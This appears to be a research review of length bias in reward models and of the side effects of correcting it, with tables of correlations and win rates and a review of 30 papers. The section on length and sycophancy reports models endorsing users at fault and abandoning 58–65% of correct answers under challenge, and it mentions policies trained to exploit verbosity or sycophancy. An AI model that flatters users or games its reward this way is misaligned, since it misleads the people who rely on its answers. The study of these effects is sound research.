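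Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 3.11 points on RewardBench across 33 reward models. The calibrated models' rankings of chatbots also agreed better with GPT-4 and people, and policies trained on calibrated rewards had higher length-controlled win rates.

Lamparth and colleagues tested this calibration and the method of Fein and colleagues, which removes a length direction from a reward model's internal representations. A small Llama model generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each of five reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The calibration cut the average correlation between reward and length across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037 but left a length bias among answers to the same prompt. The table shows length-controlled win rates on general instructions from AlpacaEval, comparing the answers selected with and without each correction.

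| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, original | Calibrated | Direction removed | Win rate, calibrated | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
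| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Removing the correlation between length and score across prompts can create one within each prompt. Suppose answers of 100 and 200 tokens to one prompt both score 1, and answers of 300 and 400 tokens to another prompt both score 3. Length makes no difference within either prompt, but a straight line fitted to all four points rises by 0.8 per 100 tokens. Subtracting that line from the scores brings the overall correlation to zero, but leaves the longer answer to each prompt 0.8 below the shorter one.

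The opposite may have happened on school mathematics problems, where all five calibrated models favoured longer answers to the same problem. If harder problems lead to longer answers with lower scores, the curve of score against length slopes down, and subtracting it favours longer answers. AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation between score and length within prompts rose from 0.030 to 0.146, and the accuracy of the answers it picked fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

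The calibration changed win rates only slightly, with two clear falls and two clear rises. Length-controlled win rates still depend somewhat on length, so some of these changes may not reflect quality. Removing the length direction raised the win rate for four models but lowered it for AllenAI-Llama-8B, even though it brought that model's within-prompt correlation close to zero. Nobody measured other features of the selected answers, so either overcorrection or substitution could explain the falls.

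The comparison also favours the second method in some ways. Fein and colleagues estimate their direction from long and short answers to the same prompt, which suits this kind of selection. Lamparth and colleagues left the strength of Huang and colleagues' calibration at its default, although users can adjust it. Lamparth and Fein also worked on both papers.

### Length and sycophancy

Lamparth and colleagues looked for a link between length and sycophancy in 14,375 responses from eight models. The prompts were Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. After controlling for the model and the prompt, responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were on average 124.5 characters shorter than those that didn't (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0).

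At four characters per token, this difference is about 31 tokens. With the strongest penalty in the main experiment, a response that endorsed the poster would gain about 2.5 points over a typical one that didn't. A developer who penalised length could therefore unintentionally encourage flattery.

The link between length and sycophancy depends on how researchers measure sycophancy. The models also gave separate one-word verdicts on whether the poster was at fault, which did not reliably correlate with the length of the full response. Lamparth and colleagues also cite a study in which training a policy to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy increased both. In that setting, discouraging length might reduce flattery.

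In the main experiment, the penalty had no clear effect on sycophancy. When the researchers challenged the policies' answers to questions, the policies abandoned 58% of their correct answers without a penalty, 65% at $\lambda = 4$ and 60% at $\lambda = 8$. The starting model already abandoned 65%. The test also measured only whether a model gives in to a challenge, which is different from endorsing someone's behaviour in a quarrel.

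### What 30 papers measured

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported the evidence needed to show that a correction had succeeded, which requires improving true quality without changing other spurious features.

- In five, quality fell in at least one setting. These include the length-balancing experiments of Singhal and colleagues and Bu and colleagues. The re-test added the papers by Huang and colleagues and Fein and colleagues.
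- Twelve reported better policies but didn't measure enough other features to rule out a side effect or a substitution. ODIN, RRM and Zhao and colleagues' curve-fitting method are in this group.
- Thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a trained policy.

The fifth paper in the first group added a length penalty to DPO. In one summarisation setting, the policy's win rate fell from about 56% to about 45%. The original researchers called the difference statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant.

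Missing measurements don't show that a correction failed, and some of the twelve may have succeeded completely. But none of the 30 papers measured the trained policy's confidence, so a change like the one in the penalty experiment would have gone unnoticed.

### From a penalty to deleted pairs

Lamparth and colleagues changed the reward during training, not the preference data. Their classification also applies to policies trained on cleaned data, because it only requires comparing the policies with and without the correction. They expect fixed test sets to be inadequate for those policies too, but they don't prove it.

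Deleting pairs could have a similar effect. Suppose the longer answer wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons. In 300 of them, the longer answer hedges and the shorter one doesn't. A developer deletes 200 of the longer answers' wins at random, leaving 400 wins on each side.

| | Longer answer wins, no difference in hedging | Longer answer wins, only it hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 450 of 700 (64%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
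| After random deletion | 300 of 550 (55%) | 100 of 250 (40%) |

To fit these win rates in the original data, a reward model would add 0.59 for the longer answer's length and subtract 0.59 for hedging, so the two cancel. After deletion, it would still subtract 0.59 for hedging but add only 0.18 for length, leaving the hedged answer 0.41 behind. With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that started out giving the hedged answer half the time would give it about once in 60 answers. The developer reduced the preference for length but unintentionally made the policy sound more certain.

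These numbers are invented, and a real effect could be much larger or smaller. The penalty in the experiment was also strong. At $\lambda = 8$ it subtracted 8 points per 100 tokens, while the deletion here lowers the longer answer's lead by 0.41 however much longer it is. The two aren't directly comparable because reward scales differ, but evidence of harm from a strong penalty may not apply to mild balancing.

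Two results described earlier also suggest that correcting for biases can have side effects. After retraining on data designed to remove other biases, a preference model that Zhang and colleagues tested favored bold text less but lists more. In Wang and colleagues' reweighting experiment, accuracy on the easy version of safety prompts that the model should answer fell by 44 points. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the drop to reduced weight on pairs in which a long, helpful answer beats a short refusal. Both results concern reward models and don't show how a policy trained on their scores would behave.

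To test this directly, researchers would train reward models on the original data, on length-balanced data and on a random subset the same size as the balanced data. The random subset would separate the effect of balancing from the effect of having fewer pairs. They would then train policies with each reward model, using several seeds and at least two starting models, and measure response length, stated confidence, refusals, flattery and factual accuracy.
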